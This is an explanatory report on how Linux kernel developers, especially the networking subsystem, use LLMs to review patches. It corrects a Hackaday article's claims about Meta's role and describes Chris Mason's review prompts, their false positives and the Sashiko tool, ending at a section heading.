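# AI review of Linux kernel patches and Meta's part in it

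## How Linux kernel patches are reviewed, and why reviewers are short of time

In October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), an article on the technology site Hackaday, reported that Linux kernel developers had secured a budget for Meta's large language models and were reviewing code with them. The article is based on an August email from Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, about running several of the most capable AI models on each proposed change.

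The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It divides a machine's memory and processor time among programs and controls the hardware, so a bug in it can crash the whole machine or let an attacker take it over. At the start of November 2026, its source had 41.6 million lines, including blank lines and comments, according to a count by the news site Phoronix quoted in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Developers divide the kernel into subsystems, such as networking or memory management, and each subsystem has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. A proposed change is called a patch, and it lists the lines to remove and add, with a message explaining why.

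### From an author's email to Torvalds

Suppose a developer finds that a network driver fails to release a block of memory each time someone unplugs the cable, and writes a fix. *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires her to email the patch as plain text in the body of the message, so that other developers can quote single lines and comment underneath. The message has to describe the problem and its visible effects on users, and the patch should solve only that problem. A script lists the maintainers and the mailing list she should send it to. For a network driver, the list is netdev, a name developers also use for the networking subsystem.

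She ends the message with tags, which are short lines in a fixed format. With a Signed-off-by tag, she certifies that she has the right to submit the code under an open-source licence. Because the patch fixes a bug, she also adds a Fixes tag, which gives the title of the change that introduced the bug and the first twelve characters of that change's identifier. Reviewers can then look up that change, and the team that maintains released kernels can work out which of them need the fix.

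Once the email reaches the list, the patch appears in patchwork, a web tool that tracks the state of every patch. The states listed in the Linux kernel documentation's *Networking subsystem (netdev)* include "Under review", "Changes requested", "Accepted" and "Rejected". Patchwork also shows the results of automated checks, most of which simply run scripts that developers already had. The author should have tested the patch before posting it, at least by checking that the kernel builds in two very broad configurations without new warnings. But a patch that leaks memory on a rarely used path can still compile, so somebody has to read it.

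Netdev's maintainers generally sort a new patch within 48 hours, and reviewers comment by replying to the email. The author must answer their comments, and the documentation warns that "ignoring reviewers is a good way to get ignored in return". If a question doesn't lead to a change in the code, the author should usually improve the explanation so that the next reader doesn't have to ask it again. The author waits at least a day, to give reviewers in other time zones a chance to respond, and then reposts the whole patch as version 2 with a note of what changed. A difficult patch can go through several rounds, and reviewers must read it again each time.

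A satisfied reviewer can reply with a Reviewed-by tag, which the author copies into the next version of the patch. With the tag, the reviewer states that they have done a technical review, that the author has dealt with their concerns, and that they know of no remaining problem that should keep the patch out. This is an opinion, not a guarantee, and it carries more weight if the reviewer is known for understanding the area and reviewing thoroughly. The author may have to remove the tag if the patch later changes substantially.

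The maintainer then applies the patch to the subsystem's tree, its own copy of the kernel source in the version-control system git. The patch becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the tree's history. Netdev keeps one tree for fixes, called net, and another for new code, called net-next. The fix for the leaking driver goes into net. About once a week, the maintainers send Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, a pull request, which is an email asking him to merge all the changes collected in net.

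New features wait in net-next for the merge window, the two weeks at the start of each release cycle when Torvalds merges new material from all the subsystems. He closes the window by publishing the first release candidate, rc1. More candidates follow roughly every week, usually up to rc7, and are expected to contain only fixes. The finished release comes out a week after the last candidate.

Torvalds has the final say on what enters the kernel, but very few patches go to him directly. He gets them in batches that can contain hundreds, so reviewers have to read them line by line earlier, on the subsystem's mailing list. If they miss a mistake, nobody can delete the bad commit from a netdev tree once the maintainers have published it. Someone has to write another patch to fix it, and that patch needs review too.

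### Writing a patch with an LLM and reviewing one

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because program code is text, an LLM can write code from a description of a task or comment on code it is given. Kernel developers use LLMs for both, and people arguing about "AI in the kernel" often don't distinguish between the two.

If maintainers accept a patch written by an LLM, the model's output becomes part of the kernel. Under the kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, the person who submits the patch is responsible for it and must understand all of it, be ready to answer review comments, and be open about where the text came from. The guidelines also apply when a person wrote the patch and an LLM wrote only its description. Jonathan Corbet, a writer at the kernel news site LWN, has worried in a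 post that people who submit large amounts of machine-generated code will not be able to maintain it, and may not care enough about it to stay and fix the problems that follow.

That worry applies little to reviewing, where the patch already exists and the LLM only comments on it. The comments change nothing in the kernel until a person acts on them. A bug in an LLM-written patch that nobody catches ends up on users' machines, whereas a false alarm in an LLM's review takes someone time to disprove. If the LLM misses a bug, the patch is no worse than it would have been without the LLM, provided human reviewers have not started reading less carefully because the LLM has already checked it.

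People also use LLMs to search for bugs in code that has been in the kernel for years. This is a kind of review, since the model only reports what looks wrong. But it usually leads to a new patch, perhaps also written by an LLM, which has to go through the whole process from the mailing list to Torvalds.

### The load of 2026

An LLM can cut the time needed to write a patch to minutes, but faster writing does not reduce the time a reviewer needs to decide whether the patch is correct. Many more patches were accepted in 2026 than in 2025.

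Linux 7.3, released on 18 October, contained 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, including 807 first-time contributors, all record numbers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). Linux 6.16, released in July 2025, had 14,639 commits from 2,057 developers, including 310 newcomers (Corbet, 2025, *Some 6.16 development statistics*). In the fifteen months between the two releases, commits grew by 28 per cent, while the number of newcomers multiplied by 2.6, rising from about 15 per cent of developers to about 27 per cent. The larger share of newcomers probably adds more work than the commit count alone suggests, because maintainers have no track record to help them judge a newcomer's patch and often have to explain the rules too.

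Line counts would be a worse measure of this, because about a third of the 7.3-rc1 patch was code for a new generation of AMD graphics chips, mostly enormous files of hardware definitions. Torvalds said that without that code things looked "pretty normal".

The next merge window, for Linux 7.4, set another record. Phoronix had counted 19,671 commits by the morning of 1 November, with rc1 due later that day. Its figures, as reported by Slashdot, show between 12,289 and 14,395 commits in every merge window from 6.15 to 7.2, then 16,267 in 7.3. The count rose about 37 per cent from 7.2 to 7.4. These counts are not comparable with the 18,765 for Linux 7.3, which covers the whole release cycle and excludes merge commits, which only record the joining of one tree to another. Phoronix appears to include merge commits, since it counts 14,395 commits for the 7.2 window, while LWN's *The rest of the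 7.2 merge window* gives 13,412 non-merge commits.

Both sets of figures understate the reviewers' work because they include only accepted patches, not those that a maintainer read and turned down. They also count a patch once even if it went through five versions.

AI's share of the growth is harder to establish. Phoronix attributes the growth to AI, but Torvalds has been more careful. In September he said AI was easy to blame for an oversized second release candidate of 7.3, and Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, took the remark as half a joke. In November he suggested that AI might not be the only reason for the size of 7.4 either. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, adds that companies may be hurrying their code in because people expect 7.4 to be the next long-term-support release, which will receive fixes for years.

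Constantin points out that counting the kernel's Assisted-by tags, which authors can use to disclose help from an AI tool, could settle the matter. However, LWN found the tag on just 31 commits in Linux 7.0 and thought it had been clear for a while that many contributors omit it when they should not. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that kernel developers have proposed dropping the disclosure requirement altogether, which may soon make the count even less reliable.

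Kicinski, a netdev maintainer, estimates in Vaughan-Nichols that between a third and a half of the 648 patches netdev had merged for the next release "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". This is one maintainer's impression of one subsystem, but maintainers see the patches themselves, and it's hard to think of a better source while the tags are so unreliable.

### Late fixes, and a reviewer who stepped back

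Some of the extra patches repair real bugs. A kernel normally needs few fixes by its seventh release candidate, but 7.2-rc7 was still receiving many in August 2026. Torvalds was not "exactly thrilled" with its size. In his announcement, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*, he called such sizes the "new normal" and attributed many of the fixes to AI review tools. Most were tiny, and nothing struck him as particularly scary. A week earlier he had called rc6 the biggest in years by number of commits, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*.

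One of the fixes in rc7 was for an eight-year-old memory management bug, a timing error that could make the kernel use memory it had already released. The announcement doesn't link this fix to an AI tool, but the bug shows what can survive years of human reading, and why many late fixes aren't simply bad news. Torvalds also did not separate tools that comment on incoming patches from tools that people run over old code. These affect reviewers' workload very differently, because a comment on an incoming patch can stop a bug before it gets in, while a bug found in old code gives reviewers another patch to read.

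In November, Linus Torvalds suggested that the surge in AI-prompted kernel patches might be starting to ease. The second release candidate of 7.4 was big, partly because he had left some code out of rc1 and partly because of "various AI fixes". But Alexei Starovoitov, lead developer of BPF, the subsystem that lets small checked programs run inside the kernel, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true" but that most other areas had probably not reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* presents these fixes as AI-written, but in the sentence Slashdot quotes, Torvalds wrote only of fixes. His optimism rests on a second-hand report from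 one subsystem. Even if the backlog of bug reports shrinks, reviewers get no immediate relief, because each fix is a patch they have to review.

That same week Lorenzo Stoakes, a principal software engineer at the chip designer Arm, told the kernel mailing list that he would generally stop reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. He apologised, and gave the volume of AI-generated patch series as the reason. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026) reports that he gave up several reviewer roles in memory management. These steps fall well short of leaving the kernel, though some headlines came close to suggesting that he had left.

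Stoakes told The Register that he had gone from seeing AI-generated work once a week to seeing it daily, and that it then grew to half of what he saw in review. He also complained about its quality. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* includes his complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". "Slop" is a common insult for careless machine-made work. When an experienced reviewer withdraws, the remaining reviewers also have more to read.

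Kicinski, who described netdev's maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", has turned to LLMs for help, and other subsystems now get LLM reviews through a program called Sashiko. An automatic review can prompt an author to fix an obvious bug before a maintainer opens the email, which saves the maintainer from reading the flawed version. It helps less with patches that are correct but hardly worth anyone's time, and Kicinski estimated that netdev had merged many such low-priority patches.

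## What Hackaday reported and what its source says

In the Hackaday article, Posch describes the reviews and also writes that kernel developers use Meta's LLMs to create and edit commit messages, and that maintainers have decided to drop the Assisted-by tag. The headline attributes the reviewing to the Linux kernel as a whole. Her source for everything except the tag is Kicinski's email of 18 August.

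That email was almost certainly the pull request asking Torvalds to merge netdev's new code for Linux 7.3. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs* covers that merge, and the passage in which Kicinski thanks Meta opens with the same words, "completely overwhelmed". On the same day, he was merging late fixes into net-next to prepare it for the pull request. So he was describing the state of one subsystem, not announcing a policy for the kernel.

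Two passages of the email circulated in a social media thread that the user davidgerard started with a satirical verse about it. In one, Kicinski writes that netdev has secured enough "LLM budget and access (thank you Meta!)" to review each patch with several frontier models, the most capable LLMs available, which he says removes some hallucinations (statements with no basis in the code). In the other, he lists chores that LLMs could take over from the maintainers.

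### Whose models read the patches

Kicinski thanks Meta for budget and access, but he doesn't say that Meta made the models. A company can pay for an LLM that another company built, and "access" could mean an account, a spending allowance or early use of a model not yet on general sale. The article seems to have turned his thanks for LLM access into "Meta's LLMs". The headline departs further from his wording with "Meta AI", which is also the name of Meta's chatbot.

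His emails from the spring make Hackaday's reading less likely. In April Satish Kharat, a Cisco developer with a driver under review, asked on the netdev list which program was producing the LLM-style reviews there. He couldn't tell from a conference talk, LWN's coverage or Sashiko itself. Kicinski replied in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* (2026) that Google's copy of Sashiko ran on its own model, Gemini, while netdev's ran on Anthropic's Claude, and that the two found different things. Ideally, he wrote, one would run Sashiko on "all three of the major LLM models" and then combine the results in another pass, but netdev couldn't afford it. He did not name the third model. He also apologised for having no authoritative page to cite, because everything was changing so fast.

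A week later he posted *[ANN] netdev foundation TSC meeting notes* (2026), the notes from a 5 May meeting of the committee that steers netdev's foundation. "Claude-shiko", evidently a nickname for Sashiko running on Claude, was working and finding slightly different issues. The committee hoped to add Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once it was broadly available on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several companies. With both Claude and Codex, the committee expected the reviews to be accurate enough to email out automatically.

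In the spring, netdev lacked the money to run more models and was waiting for access to one it wanted. In August, Kicinski reported that it had both budget and access. The simplest explanation is that Meta paid for the models netdev was already trying to get, or arranged access to them. If so, they are models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps Google.

This is an inference, because Kicinski names no model in the passage where he thanks Meta, and the latest public statement of what netdev runs appears to be from May. He doesn't mention Muse, the name of Meta's frontier models in 2026, in his April answer or the May notes, and his thanks would make just as much sense if every model came from elsewhere. Netdev could still be using a Muse model to review patches now.

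In June, the about page of Sashiko on netdev's own review site credited Google with funding all the computing and tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for LLM use. It also cited tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Read literally, this contradicts Kicinski, who had said that netdev's copy ran on Claude. However, the page also described a service that reviews everything sent to the kernel's general mailing list, which is what Google's copy does. Netdev probably installed the program and left the standard text in place. Even if the page was accurate, it does not support Hackaday's claim, because it credited Google and did not mention Meta.

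### Who runs the reviews, and for which patches

Netdev had been using AI reviews for at least eight months before Kicinski thanked Meta. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, LPC (2025), list AI reviews as part of netdev's infrastructure, along with build tests and tests on real hardware. The slides also introduce the netdev foundation, which has sponsors and pays for shared projects such as a hardware test lab. Simon Horman chairs its steering committee of nine developers, which includes Kicinski. In January, according to the earlier *[ANN] netdev foundation TSC meeting notes* (2026), some maintainers and developers were using the review tool "to limited but good effect".

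Kicinski calls netdev's copy of Sashiko "ours", and he seems to do much of the technical work himself. In April he described trying to make Sashiko work better with models run from the command line. His attempts had given worse results than just giving a model the written review instructions that Chris Mason of Meta began. The same month, in *[GIT PULL] Networking deletions for 7.1* (2026), Roman Gushchin thanked Kicinski for his contributions to Sashiko, after Kicinski had thanked him for his work on it.

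Kicinski almost certainly works for Meta. The output of netdev's automated checks lists him as a maintainer of Meta's Ethernet drivers. In *[GIT PULL] Networking for v6.9* (2024), he told Torvalds that the latest kernel seemed to deadlock when he tried it "on real Meta servers". Neither document names his employer, but it would be strange for an outsider to do both. If he is a Meta employee, the money may well have come from a request inside the company, and a Meta employee is helping to run a Meta-funded reviewer on patches from other companies, including Meta's competitors.

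Netdev is not a Meta operation. Eric Dumazet, another member of the committee, signs his patches from a Google address, and Paolo Abeni, who applies networking patches alongside Kicinski, signs his from a Red Hat address. The whole committee discussed which models to add and when to start emailing the reviews. Kicinski's thanks show that Meta helped pay, but not that it chose the models or had any say in the comments.

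How much Meta gave is also unclear. In January the foundation expected to have more than $200,000 left at the end of 2026, and the committee was looking for good ways to spend it. Three months later Kicinski said that running three models on netdev's patches would cost too much. The foundation had other projects to fund, and its notes don't show that it was paying for Claude, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that the bill for several models was large for a subsystem's budget. Kicinski's thanks are consistent with Meta giving money to the foundation, paying the model companies directly or letting netdev use Meta's existing contracts.

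LLM review reaches well beyond networking. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), the abstract of a talk for October's Linux Plumbers Conference, describes Sashiko as running on many of the kernel's mailing lists. Kicinski's email, however, was about netdev's patches and maintainers, and it gives no reason to think that Meta pays for reviews anywhere else. Google funds the service that covers the general mailing list, so it would be the better choice if a headline had to credit one company with AI review across the whole kernel.

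### The chores Kicinski wants to hand over

Posch writes as though developers already use LLMs to create and edit commit messages. In the relevant passage of his August email, Kicinski writes that netdev could "start shifting focus" to letting LLMs take care of the "busy work". His examples include editing commit messages but not creating them.

Kicinski was writing about maintainers, who may have to correct a muddled explanation before applying a patch they receive. Some patch authors have an LLM write their descriptions, but he was not discussing that practice.

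He also had in mind using LLMs to manage patchwork. For instance, an LLM could read a thread in which a reviewer asks for a correction and mark the patch "Changes requested", so a maintainer wouldn't have to. Another possible use was automating common complaints about process, since netdev's maintainers repeatedly have to remind newcomers of the rules for reposting a patch. Mistakes in either task would be a nuisance but fairly easy to correct.

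Hackaday left out the last item on Kicinski's list, which was more consequential. He suggested that LLMs could "maybe" apply patches that already have Reviewed-by tags from people the maintainers trust. An LLM would then be the one to add a patch permanently to netdev's tree. The opening post of the social media thread also omitted this suggestion, as Corbet pointed out in a reply, asking what could possibly go wrong.

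Another participant, rossmadness, brought up XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. In 2024 developers discovered that a contributor had hidden a backdoor in it after spending years winning its maintainer's trust. In rossmadness's view, a person should not be trusted blindly just because they are known.

The comparison is partly fair. Kicinski's idea keeps a human review, because a trusted person would have to vouch for a patch before it qualified. But it would remove the maintainer's final check, which is most useful when the trusted reviewer was careless, mistaken or, as with XZ Utils, malicious. How much protection would be lost depends on how closely maintainers now read patches that already have good tags. Kicinski describes netdev as overwhelmed, so maintainers may already be only glancing at some of those patches. An LLM could also run checks before applying patches, though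 he does not say whether it would.

There is no clear public sign that netdev has handed over any of this work since August. The patches it applied in the nine days after the email still carry Kicinski's or Abeni's sign-off. That is weak evidence, because patches applied by an LLM working under a maintainer's name would carry the same sign-off.

### The Assisted-by tag

The tag has little to do with reviewing, because a patch that a person wrote does not need it just because an LLM commented on it afterwards. Hackaday put the two subjects in one headline, probably because both became news within a few weeks of each other.

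The requirement was less than a year old. In December 2025 Sasha Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed a new page of kernel documentation for AI coding assistants, following a consensus maintainers had reached at their 2025 summit. The page covered licensing and sign-offs and set a format for crediting the tool. He also added a pointer to it in the kernel's README so that the tools would find it.

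Developers used the tag, but far from consistently. In his July 2026 blog post *AI in Linux*, the programmer Drew DeVault counted just over 1,200 commits with an Assisted-by tag since September 2025. LWN had found only 31 in Linux 7.0, so if both counts are right, developers probably added most of the tags in the few months after that release.

By July several maintainers wanted to change the rule. The original format named the model, and Christian Brauner, in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), objected that this gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little or no useful information to reviewers. He proposed a uniform "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet signed off on the patch, and its reviewers included Stoakes, who later cut back his reviewing because of AI-generated patches.

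Another developer replied that it would be more useful to know how far the author had relied on the LLM. A tag could indicate that the model had only translated the message or, at the other extreme, that it had done everything and the author understood none of it. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), answered that the kernel should drop the general rule. Each subsystem's maintainers could then ask for as much detail as they wanted, in the document that already sets out the subsystem's rules.

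A separate proposal that month would have deleted the section on Assisted-by from the kernel's instructions for submitting patches. In the discussion, *[PATCH] Documentation*, one maintainer explained that he used the disclosure to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. He needed only a readable statement when the patch arrived, not a tag, and another maintainer agreed. A further reply suggested putting the statement in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. A developer noted in *[PATCH] Documentation* that the guidelines on generated content, a separate page, would still ask authors to disclose their use of such tools even if the tag were removed.

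In October the maintainers settled on roughly that solution. According to LWN's report, quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed to remove the requirement for the tag but still wanted to know how a patch was made. That information would no longer have to go in the commit message, and the suggestion was to put it in the cover letter. On 9 October Levin, who had written the original page, posted the patch to drop the requirement. Posch links to that message.

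Posch writes that the change "seems certain to proceed", but the headline above her text describes the kernel as already dropping the requirement. Other outlets also disagreed about how far the change had gone. A day later, Linuxiac described it as a proposal. On 17 October, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relayed an XDA Developers report that maintainers "have ruled" that people no longer need to declare their use of LLMs. On 26 October, Antipov (2026) still used the future tense, writing in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* on a Russian security site that Linux "will stop asking" whether AI wrote the code. The maintainers had clearly made up their minds by then, but it is unclear whether Levin's patch has since gone into the kernel.

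Slashdot's headline is also wrong about what would change. Under the agreement that LWN described, authors would still be expected to tell reviewers about an LLM, but in the cover letter instead of a commit tag. The change would matter later, when someone wants to trace a bug, because a tag stays in the commit for good, while a cover letter is normally just an email. Netdev copies the cover letters of some series into its merge commits, so some disclosures could survive in the kernel's history, but a person counting LLM-assisted commits would have to search free text for them.

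LPAR's author thinks the change was meant to make it hard to tell whether generated code caused a defect, or at least conveniently has that effect. The worry is reasonable, but the tags were already too incomplete to settle the question. He also argues that companies could escape the GPL, the licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source. American law gives no copyright to AI-generated text, and the US Copyright Office wants applicants to disclose which parts of a work an AI generated. Without that record, he argues, nobody could claim copyright in the kernel at all.

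This is greatly overstated. People wrote most of the kernel before LLMs could, and removing a tag does not cancel their copyright. The tag would not have provided the record he wants either, since it shows that a tool helped with a patch but not which lines the tool wrote.

There is also a problem with Hackaday's dates. Posch writes that Torvalds defended "this decision" in a post from July, three months before the October agreement. She may have meant the introduction of Sashiko, which she mentions in the previous sentence. That would fit DeVault's account, in which Sashiko started the argument and Torvalds ended it by backing the use of AI tools. She then calls Kicinski's August email a "follow-up" to Torvalds's post, but it was a pull request for networking code, sent a month later.

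### The claims and the evidence

| Hackaday's claim | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developers review patches with Meta's LLMs | Kicinski's email of 18 August, as quoted in davidgerard's thread | Unsupported. Meta provided budget and access. In the spring netdev ran Claude and hoped to add Codex; the passage thanking Meta names no models. |
| The Linux kernel as a whole does this | The same email | Too broad. Kicinski was writing about netdev. Sashiko reviews patches on many other lists, but nothing in the quoted passages ties Meta's money to them. |
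| LLMs create and edit commit messages | The same email | Premature. Kicinski wrote of editing messages, not creating them, as work that netdev could start handing to LLMs. |
| Maintainers dropped the Assisted-by requirement | Levin's patch of 9 October; LWN's report, as quoted by LPAR | Right about the decision. Whether the patch has gone in is unclear, and maintainers still want authors to disclose the use of an LLM. |

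## The review prompts begun at Meta

The reviews for which Kicinski thanked Meta in August already relied on the work of Chris Mason, a Meta engineer who created the Btrfs filesystem. Mason maintains a public collection of review prompts, which are texts given to an LLM, containing instructions for reviewing a kernel patch and facts about the kernel. Netdev, BPF and Sashiko all use them, although LWN notes that Sashiko has its own review procedure. The collection doesn't include a model, so whoever runs a review can choose which company's LLM to use.

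### Early trials

In autumn 2025 Mason raised AI patch review on the mailing list for the Kernel Summit, an annual meeting of kernel developers. By December netdev was using his prompts, and slides from LPC show that the results appeared in patchwork as a check called "ai-review".

One early finding concerned virtio_net, a network driver for virtual machines. Simon Horman of the netdev foundation used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Mason's prompts to review the thirteenth version of a patch series that would let users set rules for sorting TCP and UDP traffic. Claude pointed to a function that used the "proto" field in a rule's record. Records for general IPv4 rules have that field, but the function could apparently also receive records for TCP and UDP rules, which have a different layout. In that case it would run past the end of the record. Horman told the mailing list that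 he couldn't convince himself the problem wasn't real.

Michael Tsirkin, a developer on the thread, hadn't heard of the tool and asked which model and prompts it used. Mason replied in *virtio_net* (2025) that netdev's automation ran Claude, but that he hoped nothing in the prompts was specific to it. As far as he knew, Kicinski was running every netdev patch in patchwork through the system.

The trials also produced false positives, reports of bugs that aren't there. In one case, the model warned about a NULL pointer, a pointer that leads to no valid data and can crash the kernel if code follows it. The developer Jonas Gorski explained that another check in the code already ruled out the danger. Mason (2025) reproduced the mistake and used it to improve the prompts' general guidance on pointers that other checks protect. Even then he couldn't get Claude to handle the patch consistently,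 and he thought the patch was at the limit of what the model could work out from general rules.

He could have added a fact about that piece of networking code, but he was trying to avoid "whack-a-mole", in which each false alarm leads to another special rule. Horman, who had used the prompts for a few weeks, said their output had impressed him.

### The order of work

By early February 2026 the repository had 143 commits. According to its README, *Review Prompts for AI-Assisted Code Review*, it has one set of prompts for the kernel and another for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems. Each set includes descriptions of common bug patterns and files of specialist knowledge, which the model loads only when it needs them. A model reviewing a filesystem patch doesn't have to read the notes on the scheduler, the code that shares out processor time. Short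 commands for reviewing, debugging and verifying let developers use the prompts without knowing how Mason has arranged the files.

NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, netdev's guide for developers, describes two ways to use the kernel prompts. In "classic" mode, the developer opens a copy of the kernel source and asks an LLM to read review-core.md. The LLM then checks the latest commit for regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

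The developer also names the range of commits to use with another file, false-positive-guide.md. The guide doesn't explain why that file needs a range, but the likely reason is that patches in a series depend on one another. For example, one patch might add a function and the next might add the first call to it. A model given only the first patch could wrongly report that the function is unused.

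The model writes its findings to review-inline.txt, a text file formatted as a reply to the patch email. The developer can read the file before deciding whether to send any of it.

On 30 January, Mason's *AI review prompt updates* (2026) asked kernel developers to comment on a second mode. In the old mode, the software sends the whole patch with every turn of the conversation, which uses a lot of tokens when the patch is large. The new mode starts with an ordinary Python script that splits the patch into chunks. The script also collects the functions and types the patch changes and works out which functions call which, so the model doesn't have to use tokens to find this out. News of Mason's request soon reached a wider audience through Phoronix and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative*.

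The model then reviews the chunks of code one at a time and, in separate tasks, looks for earlier mailing-list discussions, checks the Fixes tag and writes the final report. The search of past discussions needs semcode, another of Mason's tools, which indexes the kernel's code and commits so that a model can search them quickly. Semcode is also open source, and its code is in one of Meta's public collections. Kicinski connected it to netdev's reviews in 2025.

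The prompts include an extra task for patches that mention syzkaller or syzbot. Syzkaller is a program that tests the kernel by making huge numbers of unusual requests, and syzbot reports the crashes it finds. The prompts normally direct the model to look for bugs that a patch introduces, without checking whether the problem its author describes exists. For these patches, the model checks this too. Johannes Weiner suggested the check, and Mason said it had already caught some good issues, though he expected it to need a lot of tuning.

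Splitting the review repeats some work because each task starts with an empty context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. If two chunks use the same function, the model has to look it up twice. Mason thought the savings would help make up for this and reported that the new mode often used fewer tokens and caught more bugs. He gave no figures, but he left the old prompts in place so that others could compare the two. Netdev's guide now recommends the new mode for large patches and says the classic mode works well for small and medium ones.

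### Why general knowledge isn't enough

Many parts of the kernel use a technique called read-copy-update (RCU), which lets code read shared data without taking a lock. Suppose one processor is looking up a network route while another deletes it. The second processor takes the route out of the table immediately, but the kernel waits to free the route's memory until every reader that might have found it has finished. For this to work, readers must mark where they start and finish. In this simplified example, the code gets it wrong:

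```
rcu_read_lock();
route = rcu_dereference(table->route);
rcu_read_unlock();
send_packet(packet, route->device);
```

The third line signals that the reader has finished, but the fourth still uses the route. If the kernel frees the route's memory between the two, the fourth line reads whatever that memory now holds. The code compiles and will nearly always pass a test, because the bug appears only if the memory is freed in that brief gap.

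The Linux kernel documentation's *Review Checklist for RCU Patches* warns against letting a pointer "leak" out of the protected section in this way unless the code has first protected the data by other means, such as a reference count. A reference count tracks how many pieces of code are using an object, and the kernel keeps the object in memory until the count reaches zero. If the example had taken a reference to the route before the third line, the fourth would be safe.

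A reviewer needs both the rule and the exception. But a patch shows only the changed lines and a few around them, and the function that takes the reference may be in another file. A model that doesn't look there can report a bug that doesn't exist, or miss a real one by wrongly assuming that the function takes a reference. Written guidance can direct the model to check that function, and a guide to a particular subsystem can list the functions that take references.

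The RCU checklist is part of the kernel's documentation, but Mason's repository has a guide to locks, locking.md. In *DEPT (the dependency tracker) as AI review prompt?* (2026), the developer Harry Yoo proposed a similar guide for deadlocks, in which pieces of code wait for one another forever. DEPT, an experimental tool, can detect deadlocks that the kernel's existing checker misses, but it can also raise many false alarms that people have to investigate. Yoo suggested writing down DEPT's rules and having an LLM apply them and discard the false alarms. He reported no results, but his proposal shows that at least one developer saw the prompts as a possible substitute for some specialised software.

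Deciding how much a prompt should contain is harder. Roman Gushchin, Sashiko's main developer, argued in a March exchange with Mason and Stoakes that a short list of things to check could help a lot with finding bugs and avoiding false positives, while lengthy documentation might do harm (*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, 2026). In April he said that the big frontier models had almost certainly trained on the kernel's source and already contained a lot of information about it. He thought prompts should cover what changed after a model's training and knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a decision made in a conference hallway.

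By that standard, a frontier model may need to be told how a particular subsystem uses RCU, especially if the code has changed recently, but it probably doesn't need a general explanation of RCU.

### Who writes the guides, and who checks them

Mason always wanted each subsystem's maintainers to own the prompts that describe it. In *Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility* (January 2026), he said that the maintainers of the scheduler and of NFS, a network filesystem, had contributed guides to their own code. The BPF and block-storage material had gone through review before he added it. If a subsystem's maintainers weren't interested, he would include only details that were obviously correct, or not run reviews on its patches at all.

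He was replying to Stoakes, the memory-management reviewer who cut back his work in November. Stoakes thought the prompts were promising but worried about errors in the invariants they describe, the conditions that the code relies on always being true. He argued that a document with subtly wrong invariants would be worse than none, and suggested that knowledgeable maintainers sign off on the text with Reviewed-by tags. Mason agreed.

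Three months later, when Stoakes spoke out against having LLMs write kernel documentation, Mason told him that the subsystem guides in the repository were "mostly AI generated", which Stoakes hadn't known. Mason expected reviewers to find mistakes in them but didn't think they were wrong enough to be useless. He had linked to one of the six memory-management guides, and Stoakes joked that the link made him want to fix it. Mason admitted that this was deliberate and that he hoped for corrections to all six.

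An LLM can draft guides to a large codebase much faster than its maintainers can, and a rough guide may well be better than none. But Stoakes was right to ask for expert review. A mistake in a guide can do more damage than a mistake in a single review, because it can affect every review that uses the guide. A developer who receives the resulting comment may not know that the error came from the guide.

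Tabba, a Google engineer, wrote and still maintains the guides for KVM, the kernel's system for running virtual machines, and for arm64, its support for 64-bit Arm processors. The guides have helped catch real bugs, but he also found one claim in them that had been wrong from the start and another that was correct until the code changed.

Besides Mason, the contributors include a Google engineer and maintainers of several subsystems. Developers have also used the prompts with models other than Anthropic's. In December 2025 the developer Theodore Ts'o said that he and others had used them successfully with Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, in a message that Mason quoted in *Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility* (2025). In January, Mason still thought that proper support for Gemini would need more changes.

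These two views are compatible if facts about the kernel transfer between models more easily than review instructions do. In March Gushchin wanted to keep the facts separate from the instructions so that developers could use the same facts with different tools. He and Mason were working with different models and review procedures and could barely test each other's setups. Mason had already removed most of the procedural text from his prompts in December to concentrate on how the kernel works.

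### A missing condition in napi_consume_skb()

Facts about the kernel can go in its source code instead of a prompt, where both people and LLMs would find them. Kicinski tried this with one fact in January, in *net: add kdoc for napi_consume_skb()* (2026).

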